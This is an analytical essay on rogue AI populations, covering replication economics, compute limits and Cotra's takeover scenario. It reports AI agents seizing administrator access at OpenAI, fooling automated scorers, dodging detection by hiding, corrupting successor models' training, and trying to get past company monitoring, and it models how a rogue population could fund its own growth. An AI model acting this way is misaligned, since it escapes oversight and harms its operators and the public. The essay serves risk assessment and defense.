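Botnets show how quickly growth can slow. The malware Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at over 600,000 that November, according to 凤凰网. It doubled only about three more times after the first day. Botnets can also grow large without becoming much more dangerous. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Their operators had rented out the devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some accompanied by demands for money. These are serious crimes, but they still count as a nuisance on the scale used here.

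Natural selection might keep a rogue population small. If defenders tend to first find the copies that steal the most and are easiest to notice, the survivors will be those that steal little and spread slowly. Segerie mentions that an AI might play dead to avoid elimination, as organisms did in one simulation of evolution. Playing dead could be a way to wait for a chance to grow, or the population could keep living that way indefinitely.

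The best reply is that the limit on a rogue population's size would keep rising. The population could switch to a better model whenever one appeared, and cheaper processors would lower its costs. Mirai, by contrast, could improve only when its operators changed the software. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $1 an hour with this year's model, it only breaks even. If next year's model lets it earn $1.10, a population that has stayed small for years could begin to double. On this account, the population only has to survive until conditions improve, and defenders could infer little about its future growth from the years it stayed small.

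This answers the comparison with botnets, but once a model good enough to support growth is freely available, anyone could use it to start a new population, whether or not an old one had survived. The old population would be more dangerous than a new one only because of what it had already gathered, such as money, hijacked machines, false identities, human helpers and knowledge of how defenders search. The claim that time favors the population therefore depends mostly on reinvestment. The replication experiments of 2026 did not test whether agents could build up such resources for months while people tried to find them.

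## The case that they matter mainly by worsening other dangers

Some researchers think that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would do better to stay inside an AI company than to escape, because there it would not have to gather machines and money first. On this version of the complication view, the greatest danger is an internal rogue deployment. A population outside matters mostly because it could help such a deployment or worsen some other crisis.

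### Why a misaligned AI might stay inside

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, made this case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI company has enormous computing power, and rogue agents with an ordinary employee's access could use some of it. The company also has new models before anyone else and the trust of businesses, governments and armed forces, which increasingly rely on its models. Agents in what Cotra calls the "hardscrabble world of the outside" would have none of these advantages.

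The July attack illustrates the point about new models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. The advantage in computing power may also grow, since Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to own most of the world's supply from 2028.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* reaches the same ranking by comparing the worst cases. An AI that escaped would probably fall behind companies and governments running a similar model on far more computers, and it would have no access to the developer's internal work. An AI that stayed inside the company might use a quarter of its computing power unnoticed and tamper with anything running there. It would then effectively control the company's core operations and could sabotage research on making later models safe. Redwood Research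 thinks this would be about as bad as a problem can get, but calls its feasibility "quite unclear". This scenario would be most plausible once AI systems do most AI research by themselves, because people would then know less about what the company's computers are doing.

Agents inside a company also don't have to earn money to keep running. Wiblin (2026), in a video about METR's research, describes a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and newer models may do better, but the result counts against any forecast in which a population pays for its own growth.

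The disadvantage of staying inside is that one owner controls all the machines. On July 19, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the computers they were running on. Cotra says they did it so conspicuously that the company's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down. No one could do that to a population scattered across thousands of computers with different owners. A misaligned AI would therefore have more power inside a company but a better chance of surviving outside, and it might want copies in both places.

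### From a foothold to hard power

In August 2026 Cotra described how an internal rogue deployment could end in a takeover. The scenario begins with agents like those in the July attack, looking for anything that might help them cheat. They start extra agents that no human knows about, perhaps a hundred or 10,000, and these weaken the systems meant to find them. Meanwhile, the company keeps training new models. The rogue agents recruit each one, or corrupt its training so that it is loyal to them, and every new model makes the deployment larger and harder to detect.

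Meanwhile, the company is handing over more of its research and daily operations to AI. Eventually the rogue agents control how the company runs and what its future models are like. If governments and militaries depend on those models by then, the agents can seize control of weapons and other means of force.

Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the start of this sequence. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment by early 2027 unless the companies dramatically improve their security. She does not predict a takeover by that date, though she suspects the July attack may have been the last clear warning.

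One objection is that the July agents hardly thought about people. They worked hard to fool an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. Cotra doubts that this is reassuring, because she thinks they would have worked just as hard to fool human reviewers if the paper they had read about the test had described human reviewers instead. Researchers could test this by rerunning the experiment with different instructions, but OpenAI has withdrawn the main model even from its own researchers.

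Wanting to pass a test is also very different from wanting to control a government. Cotra argues that a hidden group would change over time. Agents might create it to help them cheat, but the plans and messages that helped the group survive would be the ones that lasted, until survival became its purpose. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it because no known group of agents has lasted long enough for anyone to see its aims change.

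The later steps depend on people continuing to delegate work to AI. This is realistic, since companies are already doing so as fast as they can, but each handover is also a chance to check what the agents are doing. Cotra accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but she doesn't think it would guarantee discovery, because the agents could wait.

### What METR found inside the companies

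METR had examined the first step of this sequence before the July attack. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. The report's main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

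"Minimal" here means very small, and at Anthropic it meant enough computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. The motive was also modest. Companies limit how much computing power an agent may use on a task, and training rewards agents for appearing to succeed, so an agent that is running low has a reason to look for more. In one case that Wiblin describes, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular OpenAI model, but the account it had been given was out of credit. It searched the internet for a free model and used that instead, reasoning that the scorer would check only the result.

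METR placed David Rein inside Anthropic for three weeks to play a malicious Claude, and he found several weaknesses that could let an agent start a rogue internal deployment. He judged that Anthropic's monitoring was not likely to catch any given rogue action. But serious sabotage takes many actions, and he estimated that the company would discover the agent within a few days, or at most a few weeks, and reverse most of what it had done. Anthropic and OpenAI also require two people to approve access to model weights, which makes it harder for an internal deployment to send copies of itself outside.

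The models' poor judgment was also an important protection. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and the models could barely tell which ones worked. Agents trying to hide their actions often made themselves more conspicuous.

In July, the agents at OpenAI reached much further into the company's systems than a minimal deployment would, but they did not last. The attack was therefore consistent with METR's conclusion that agents could start a rogue deployment but not maintain one. That conclusion may not hold for much longer, because it rests partly on agents' weak planning and judgment, which every AI company is trying to improve. METR intended to repeat the study later in 2026.

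### What a population outside could add

An outside population could be a refuge for a misaligned AI inside a company. Cotra thinks rogue agents would have reason to set one up even if they could not steal their own weights, because they could run open-weight models elsewhere with instructions to help. Patel points out that Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters, because deleting the intruders' programs would not have stopped them from starting again. He doubts every other computer in the world is better protected. Outside helpers might give an internal deployment a second chance after the company had found and removed it. But the helpers would be running weaker models and could not replace the computing power the company had taken back. Investigators could also look for the helpers' contact with agents inside the company.

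A state or criminal group might hire or capture a rogue population. Redwood Research suggests that an escaped AI could try to ally with a government that has plenty of computing power but was unable to steal the model. The alliance would give the population the computing power it most lacks, and give the government a model it could not otherwise have. The government would have much less reason to ally with a population running an open-weight model, which it could download itself. It would gain only the machines and accounts that the agents had already collected, and the ability to deny responsibility for what they did.

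The clearest evidence of how a rogue population could worsen a crisis between states comes from a set of exercises at RAND, an American research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former officials, analysts and researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and no one knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to preempt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But players thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not act against China and also get its help. They learned a week later in the game that AI agents were responsible, by which point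 a real government might already have sent ships. In the July attack, OpenAI did not say that the agents were its own until July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Willison, 2026). Rival governments would have less reason to believe each other than those two companies, which were willing to work together, and a state could also blame its own attack on rogue AI.

Rogue agents could also tie up defenders during some other emergency. Many players in the RAND exercises thought current US capabilities could not deal with the attack in the scenario. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. The people best able to hunt rogue agents on the internet would often be the same people who watch for an internal rogue deployment, investigate foreign hackers or help hospitals recover.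 An outbreak that was only a nuisance by itself could therefore do more harm during another emergency. No one has measured how many specialists an outbreak would occupy or for how long, so the size of this effect is a guess.

Rogue agents would also be a problem for an agreement to slow down AI development, because they would not observe it. Patel compares pausing in such a world to getting rid of mosquitoes in Florida, and Redwood Research warns that an escaped AI might make a pause unworkable "in ways that are quite lethal". The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* asks whether people would have to keep building more powerful AI indefinitely in case a rogue one was hiding somewhere. Governments that wanted to keep racing would find this a convenient argument even if no such AI existed. The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A rogue population without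 frontier compute could not train a frontier model, so it would gain little on the companies in six months. Over several years, it could benefit from better methods and cheaper chips while everyone else paused.

### A fictional example

Most of these effects occur together in Alvin Ånestrand's story Rogue Replication, which branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. Both are fiction, though meant as serious attempts to think through the future. Ånestrand assumes that a model able to replicate appears in early 2026, and that one good enough to start a wave of rogue AIs becomes freely available about six months later. People then release copies on purpose and give many of them money to get started. He also assumes that governments could remove all the rogue AIs only by shutting down most data centers, and that the AIs lack the computing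 power to improve themselves much.

In the story, there are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, and they are a serious nuisance. About 70% focus on earning money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare with state resources, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are trying to cause destruction. (Any cyberwarfare agents still directed by a state would not count as rogue under the definition used here.) The destructive AIs attack power grids and water plants, but most attacks fail because the AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals.

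In the story, the danger grows when states get involved. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The United States responds by letting Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and copies of it rent computers from commercial providers. One provider, or one of its employees, realizes what is running on its machines and sells the weights. Within a month of its deployment, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and most of the rogue population has switched to it. Rival companies get it too, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to two months and puts it under pressure to release its models sooner. There are now about a million rogue AIs, and a terrorist group has started using a few copies of Agent-2 to develop a biological weapon.

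In this part of Ånestrand's story, states use the rogue population as a tool, and it burdens defenders and gives companies a reason to hurry, which speeds up the race. But the constant crises later help end the race by persuading the United States and China to cooperate earlier and more sincerely than in *AI 2027*. The story ends with a stable division of power between them under treaty.

Unlike in the story, there was no public evidence in November 2026 of even one self-sustaining rogue population, let alone 100,000 rogue AIs. Ånestrand seems to have been too pessimistic about how soon people would release capable agents with money and instructions to spread, or about how well such agents would survive. The story is still useful because it shows how a population that cannot improve itself could become more dangerous through the decisions of governments, companies and thieves.

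### A separate path or a multiplier

A rogue population is a separate path to catastrophe only if it could cause one without a rogue deployment inside an AI company, rival states close to war, or a government that wants its help. If it needs one of these, it is a multiplier, making an existing danger more likely or more severe.

Fiction gives some idea of what a separate path requires. Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four stories by other writers about AIs that escape. In one, an AI called Clippy destroys humanity from outside any company, but the writer gives it a billion hacked devices and a very efficient way to train itself across them. In another, copies of an AI called U3 spread on the internet and work closely with the original, but most of its improvement happens inside the company that built it. U3 also stirs up a conflict between the United States and China to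 improve its chances. In a third, weak AIs leak onto the internet and cause trouble, but they are only one of many forces changing the world. These stories aren't evidence of what would happen, but Clippy can manage without a company only because its author has given it the equivalent of frontier compute.

Current evidence better supports the view that rogue AI populations matter mainly by worsening other dangers. Agents have gained administrator access inside an AI company, and people playing senior officials have struggled to choose a response without knowing who was attacking them. There is no comparable evidence that a population running open-weight models on scattered machines could cause a catastrophe on its own. That could change if such models become much more capable, or if some routes to mass death turn out to need little computing power.

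A rogue population could add substantial risk even if it only worsens other dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover from inside an AI company is 10%, and that a rogue population outside would raise it to 12%. The population would then add two percentage points of risk, twice as much as a separate path to takeover with a 1% chance of success. But if companies cut the 10% to 1% and the population still raised the risk by a fifth, it would add only 0.2 points.

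Criminals and foreign agencies already tie up defenders and disguise the origin of their attacks. A rogue AI population would add most where human attackers are easiest to restrain. A government can threaten another government, order its own hackers to stop during a crisis, or sign a treaty and accept inspections. None of this works on agents that no one controls, so the effects on crises between states and on a slowdown look more distinctive than the burden on defenders. Those effects also do not require a powerful population, because the mere suspicion that a rogue population exists might be enough to confuse a crisis or undermine an agreement.

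### Where to spend effort

If rogue populations matter mainly by worsening other dangers, most of the effort should go into those dangers. Cotra wants governance to concentrate on frontier systems, which she considers far more dangerous at any given time than open-weight ones. AI companies would need to monitor the agents working inside them and be able to investigate those agents without relying entirely on other agents. Governments would need ways to establish quickly who or what is behind an attack, and to share the evidence with rivals who have reason to doubt it. Anyone negotiating a slowdown would have to plan for rogue agents from the start, for example by agreeing on a joint effort to hunt them and on what would justify resuming development.

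If rogue AI populations are a separate path to catastrophe, making AI companies safer would leave much of the danger in place. More money should go into finding outbreaks while they are small, checking who rents large amounts of computing power, and protecting the hospitals and water systems that are slowest to install fixes. Decisions about which models to release with open weights would also matter much more, because those models would be enough to start a catastrophe.

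Some measures make sense either way. Players in the RAND exercises called these "no-regret" responses. The examples Smith and colleagues list include stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, and the ability to isolate data centers that an attacker may have compromised.

Redwood Research offers a rough order of priorities for an AI company willing to pause for about six months to deal with misalignment. Preventing rogue internal deployments comes first, getting useful, unsabotaged work out of possibly misaligned AIs second, and preventing escapes third. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, preventing escapes might move up to second, because an escaped copy would have years to catch up or make the pause collapse.

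## Whether lack of computing power caps their size

A rogue population that pays for its own computers can grow only while its agents earn more than they cost, as Segerie's test requires. Its size depends on how soon the easy income runs out, how fast defenders remove agents and how much hardware the agents can obtain. A short calculation can combine the first two factors.

### A growth calculation

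Let N be the number of agents. Each costs c dollars a day to run. Starting one more costs k dollars, which might pay for a deposit and a false identity. Defenders and accidents remove a share d of the agents each day. The first agents find the easiest jobs and victims and earn r₀ dollars a day each, but income per agent falls as the population grows:

r(N) = r₀ / (1 + N/M)

Here M is the number of agents at which income per agent has fallen to half of r₀. If the agents spend their whole surplus on new agents, the population grows each day by this fraction:

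(r(N) − c)/k − d

Growth stops when the fraction reaches zero. At that point each agent earns c + dk, just enough to pay its running costs and its share of replacing lost agents. The population therefore settles at

N* = M(r₀/(c + dk) − 1)

Suppose that r₀ is $40, c is $20, k is $200 and d is 2%. An early agent has $20 left over each day, a tenth of the price of a new agent, so the population at first grows by 10% a day before losses and 8% after them. At that rate it doubles in about nine days. It eventually settles at N*, which is two thirds of M. If defenders remove 10% a day instead of 2%, N* is zero, because losses match the fastest possible growth.

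The table changes one or two of these figures at a time.

| Change from the first case | Early growth per day | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.67 × M |
| No removals (d = 0) | 10% | 1 × M |
| Faster removal (d = 7%) | 3% | 0.18 × M |
| Still faster removal (d = 10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Costlier new agents (k = $1,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Higher running costs (c = $33) | 1.5% | 0.08 × M |
| Free computing, fast removal (c = 0, d = 10%) | 10% | 1 × M |

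A removal rate of 7% a day roughly matches the ten-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite, if defenders remove every agent they detect and are equally likely to find an agent on any day. That median comes from company networks, so it is a better guide to hijacked servers than to rented ones.

Even if nobody removes any agents, the population stops growing at M because income runs out. Since d and k appear in the formula for N* only as a product, making new agents five times as expensive limits the population as much as removing agents five times as fast. Identity checks on people who rent computers could raise that expense, and so limit the population as much as hunting down rogue agents.

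All these figures are illustrative. The least certain is r₀, which might be zero for today's models, since Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in the four-day trial that Wiblin describes. M is also unknown. If M were 100,000, a population that started with one agent and grew at the average rate would take about six months to reach 60,000, which is 90% of its final size.

### What the calculation leaves out

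Stolen hardware changes the result most, because it cuts c to almost nothing. A population that would die out on rented machines at d = 10% could grow to M on stolen ones. Breaking in may also cost little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. An attack that works on thousands of machines adds very little to the cost of each new agent. But the formula also leaves out the scarcity of suitable machines to steal. That scarcity may ease, since Air and colleagues point out that their two smaller successful models could run on high-end consumer graphics cards, and this would add many home computers to the supply.

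The formula also holds the quality and price of AI models constant. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents. If this cut c from $20 to about $11, the population in the first case would settle at 1.6 times M instead of two thirds of M.

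But law-abiding agents would also become cheaper, and there will be a great many of them. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively cheap model. They are unsure whether there will be enough work for that many. If there isn't, competition should push the price of an agent's work down toward the cost of running it. A rogue agent also has to cover its share of the cost of replacing lost agents, so it would struggle to support itself on legal work that any other agent could do. It would need to earn the extra money from crime, or from customers who had some reason to avoid legal providers.

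The formula also doesn't account for sudden takedowns, because it has defenders remove the same share of agents every day. Suppose a cloud company closed half of a population's accounts in one afternoon. With the figures from the first case, the population would be back to 90% of its final size in about six weeks. A takedown that removed 99% of the agents would set it back about three and a half months. Neither takedown would change the final size unless it also made income harder to earn or new agents harder to start. A very small population, however, can die out by chance. If agents start and stop at random at the rates in the first case, a single founding agent has about a one in five chance of leaving no lasting population.

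### The price of running an agent

At a running cost of $20 a day, a computer can cost 83 cents an hour to rent. On November 14, 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed a graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory from 80 cents an hour on two online marketplaces, though the typical price was $1.38, or $33 a day. Such a card has enough memory for the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiment. Several agents can share one card, which makes each one cheaper to run but slower.

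Better chips cost much more to rent. In late November, the H100, the older Nvidia chip that ran the mid-sized Qwen model, cost $2.95 an hour, compared with $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rental price estimates also depend on whether they use advertised prices or actual payments. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

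The strongest open-weight models need eight of the newer chips, because the model's weights and each agent's working data must all fit in the chips' memory. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), aistack, a benchmarking project of the research center imec, ran several models on 64 real coding tasks. GLM-5.2 ran 24 sessions at once on eight B200s. Kimi K3 has 1.4 terabytes of weights, about twelve times as much as the mid-sized Qwen model. It would not run on eight B200s because the weights nearly filled their 1.5 terabytes of memory, but it ran 16 sessions on eight B300s.

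At the November prices, a GLM-5.2 agent on a fully occupied machine would cost about $76 a day and a Kimi K3 agent about $130, roughly four and six and a half times the $20 in the calculation. The first agent on a new machine would have to earn $1,800 to $2,100 a day until others joined it. A population running the best open-weight models would therefore have to save for each new machine, and losing one would shut down 24 GLM-5.2 agents or 16 Kimi K3 agents.

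A rogue population that paid to run larger models would get more skilled agents. The model that fits on a single chip solved roughly a third of the tasks in aistack's test. GLM-5.2 solved 62.5%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 solved 86%, although its training data may have included some of the tasks. Better agents should be able to earn more, so r₀ and c would rise together. No one knows whether a rogue population would do better with many weak agents or fewer strong ones.

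The calculation can also convert an estimate of total income into a number of agents. METR concluded in 2024 that no decisive barriers prevented rogue agents from multiplying to "thousands or millions of human-equivalents", as quoted on the website Longterm Wiki. METR first thought that agents might struggle to earn enough, but changed its mind after looking at crimes such as business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks a company to send money. With 5% of that market, rogue agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

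In the first case, a population at its final size spends $24 per agent per day, or about $8,800 a year. An income of $300 million a year, for example, would support about 34,000 such agents, or about 10,000 if they ran GLM-5.2. A million agents would need nearly $9 billion a year at the lower cost and $29 billion at the higher one. METR's example therefore supports the "thousands" in its conclusion much better than the "millions", which would require many such sources of income or a very large supply of stolen machines.

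### Who controls the hardware

An agent with enough money to rent computers may still find none available. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that short-notice rentals were sold out for every type of AI chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people had expected these older chips to get cheaper.

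A shortage of computing power is especially hard on a renter without a legal identity. Most rentals last at least six months, and the two sides negotiate them directly. A rogue agent could more easily use the short-term market, where many customers compete for leftover capacity, or rent from someone subletting part of a larger contract. SemiAnalysis had heard of several such sublets. The low marketplace prices might hold for the first few dozen agents but not for the next thousand, so c would probably rise with N.

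Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total. About 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A few companies and one government could therefore close most of the market to customers who cannot prove their identity.

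But a rogue population would need only a tiny part of the total. One thousandth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run almost two million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the big owners except Meta are major cloud companies that rent computers to others, so their large share keeps rogue agents out only if they check their customers. The remaining 29% of the world's computing power belongs to many smaller owners, which have less staff to check theirs.

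Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well such controls work. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet smugglers took an estimated 100,000 or more there in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. Trade data suggest that about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. For comparison, 67,000 agents running GLM-5.2 would need about 22,000 B200s. Smugglers have human staff, shipping companies and wealthy customers, so rogue agents might do worse. But an agent that rents a computer does not have to move anything across a border.

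Epoch AI also judges that smuggling is unlikely to bring China the millions of chips it would need to come close to the big American companies. Export controls that leak enough hardware to run tens of thousands of agents can still keep a buyer far behind the leading companies.

### Moving a large model

Another common objection is that large models are too bulky to spread unnoticed. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a company network would probably look suspicious to anyone monitoring it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, agrees that a current model's size would make its spread easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hintze ran experiments on how language models might reproduce and evolve, but did not test how easily anyone would detect them.

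Slow copying is the weaker part of the objection, because copying takes little time compared with the nine days the population takes to double in the first case. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary for a server, the mid-sized Qwen model's 119 gigabytes would take about 16 minutes to copy, and Kimi K3 would take about three hours. On a connection a tenth as fast, Kimi K3 would take more than a day.

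How easily rogue AIs can be noticed matters more. Air and colleagues list several signs that defenders could look for, such as large file transfers, unusual activity on the chips, new programs for running AI models, and scanning of the network. They explain that these signs are ambiguous because companies that work with AI move large models and start such programs every day. The agents in their experiment also used several methods to copy the files and set up each machine differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Defenders could recognize the weights themselves, since each copy is exact, but law-abiding users of the same open-weight model have identical files.

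In some runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded the weights from there instead of moving them from the old machine. To a network administrator, this would look like any other customer downloading a popular model. An agent that rents a new computer also avoids the victim's network, and the cloud company may have no reason to find a large download odd.

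The objection is therefore strong against a population running a stolen copy of a closed frontier model. Such a model may be very large, nobody can download it from a public site, and its owner has strong reason to look for it. The objection is also fairly strong against agents that break into offices, hospitals or schools, where a sudden 100-gigabyte transfer and a busy graphics processor would be unusual. It is weak against open-weight models on rented machines. Small models like those Zhou and Freeman studied avoid much of the problem even on stolen hardware.

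### Running agents and training frontier models

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over the year, about half of its computing power went to research and training, and the rest ran models for customers. The whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. An agent needs a share of one chip, or at most of an eight-chip machine. A population therefore needs many thousands of times less hardware to exist than to build a frontier model.

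Growth in numbers would not close this gap. If M were 100,000, the population in the first case would settle at 67,000 agents and spend about $490 million a year on computing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the population's annual budget in less than five days. The gap would also widen, because the amount of AI computing power the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months, while a population that has reached its final size stops growing unless its income rises or its costs fall.

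Even a rogue population that found the money for the hardware could not easily hide it. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large AI data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026. Data centers of this size need power stations, building permits and contracts worth billions of dollars, and researchers already count them from the outside. Lack of frontier compute therefore firmly caps the size of a population outside the AI companies. The cap would hold even if every cloud company were careless about its customers, because the obstacle is the quantity of chips, money and electricity required. It would not hold for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, and it does not stop a population from downloading better models.

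The cap on the number of running agents is much looser. There are enough suitable chips for millions of agents, and thousands could fit into the part of the market that nobody watches closely. The limits on their number would be low income, cloud companies that refuse anonymous customers, and defenders who find agents within days. Income is partly outside anyone's control, since it depends on what the agents can do and whom they can rob. The other two limits depend on enforcement, and in the first case a small difference in daily losses determines whether the population grows. A population that loses 2% of its agents a day doubles every nine days, while one that loses 10% never grows.

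## How they could raise their own abilities

A population outside the AI companies cannot afford to train a frontier model, but it could still become much more capable than it was at the start. In rough order of cost, it might download a better model, buy help from one, make better use of the model it has, retrain that model, train a new one or obtain stolen weights. AI companies would be improving at the same time, so it helps to measure each method in months of AI progress.

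### Moving to a newer open-weight model

Replacing the model is the cheapest option because the developer has already paid to train the new one. The population needs only a machine with enough memory for the new weights. How much it gains depends on the capability lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as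 slightly wider than in October 2025.

Hacking skill matters more to a rogue population than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, also found a four-month lag in hacking, but put GLM-5.2's overall ability about six months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that range for the newer GLM-5.3.

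Open-weight models used to lag further behind closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis, they did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, until July 2024. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025. Six months is a reasonable working estimate for late 2026.

Many rogue populations would be further behind than that, because the best open-weight models are becoming too large for cheap hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A population running on hijacked home computers would need a far smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year, so twelve months is a cautious estimate of how far behind such a population would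 be.

This way of improving also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, infers that China's government is watching the risks and would act if it found a serious one. If releases stopped, a population could keep using the last good model forever, but it would fall another month behind every month.

A new model might not share the old one's aims. The population would have to pass on its purpose through notes and instructions, which the new model could refuse to follow. Further training can remove that reluctance, but a person or an AI system would have to carry it out.

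### What the lag means in hours of work

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. For METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model that trails the frontier by L months therefore has a time horizon shorter by a factor of

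2^(L/3.6)

For a six-month lag, the factor is about 3.2. The last column of the table assumes that the trend and the lag both hold for another year.

| Lag | Times shorter than the frontier | Time horizon now | Time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours | 272 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 153 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |

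The factors are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the factor for a six-month lag between about 2.9 and 3.6. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon of 8.5 hours might be anywhere from about 4 to 20 hours.

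An agent with an 8.5-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and a failure that is harmless in a test could expose a hidden agent to the people looking for it. AI also does better on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing whom to trust or when to stay quiet is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

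The faster the frontier moves, the further a given lag leaves a rogue population behind in ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives seven months as the earlier doubling time for time horizons, and at that pace a six-month lag would have made a population's time horizon only 1.8 times shorter. Time horizons now double faster, so a six-month lag leaves a population further behind than it would have a few years ago.

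The gap may widen again, because AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

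### Buying access to commercial models

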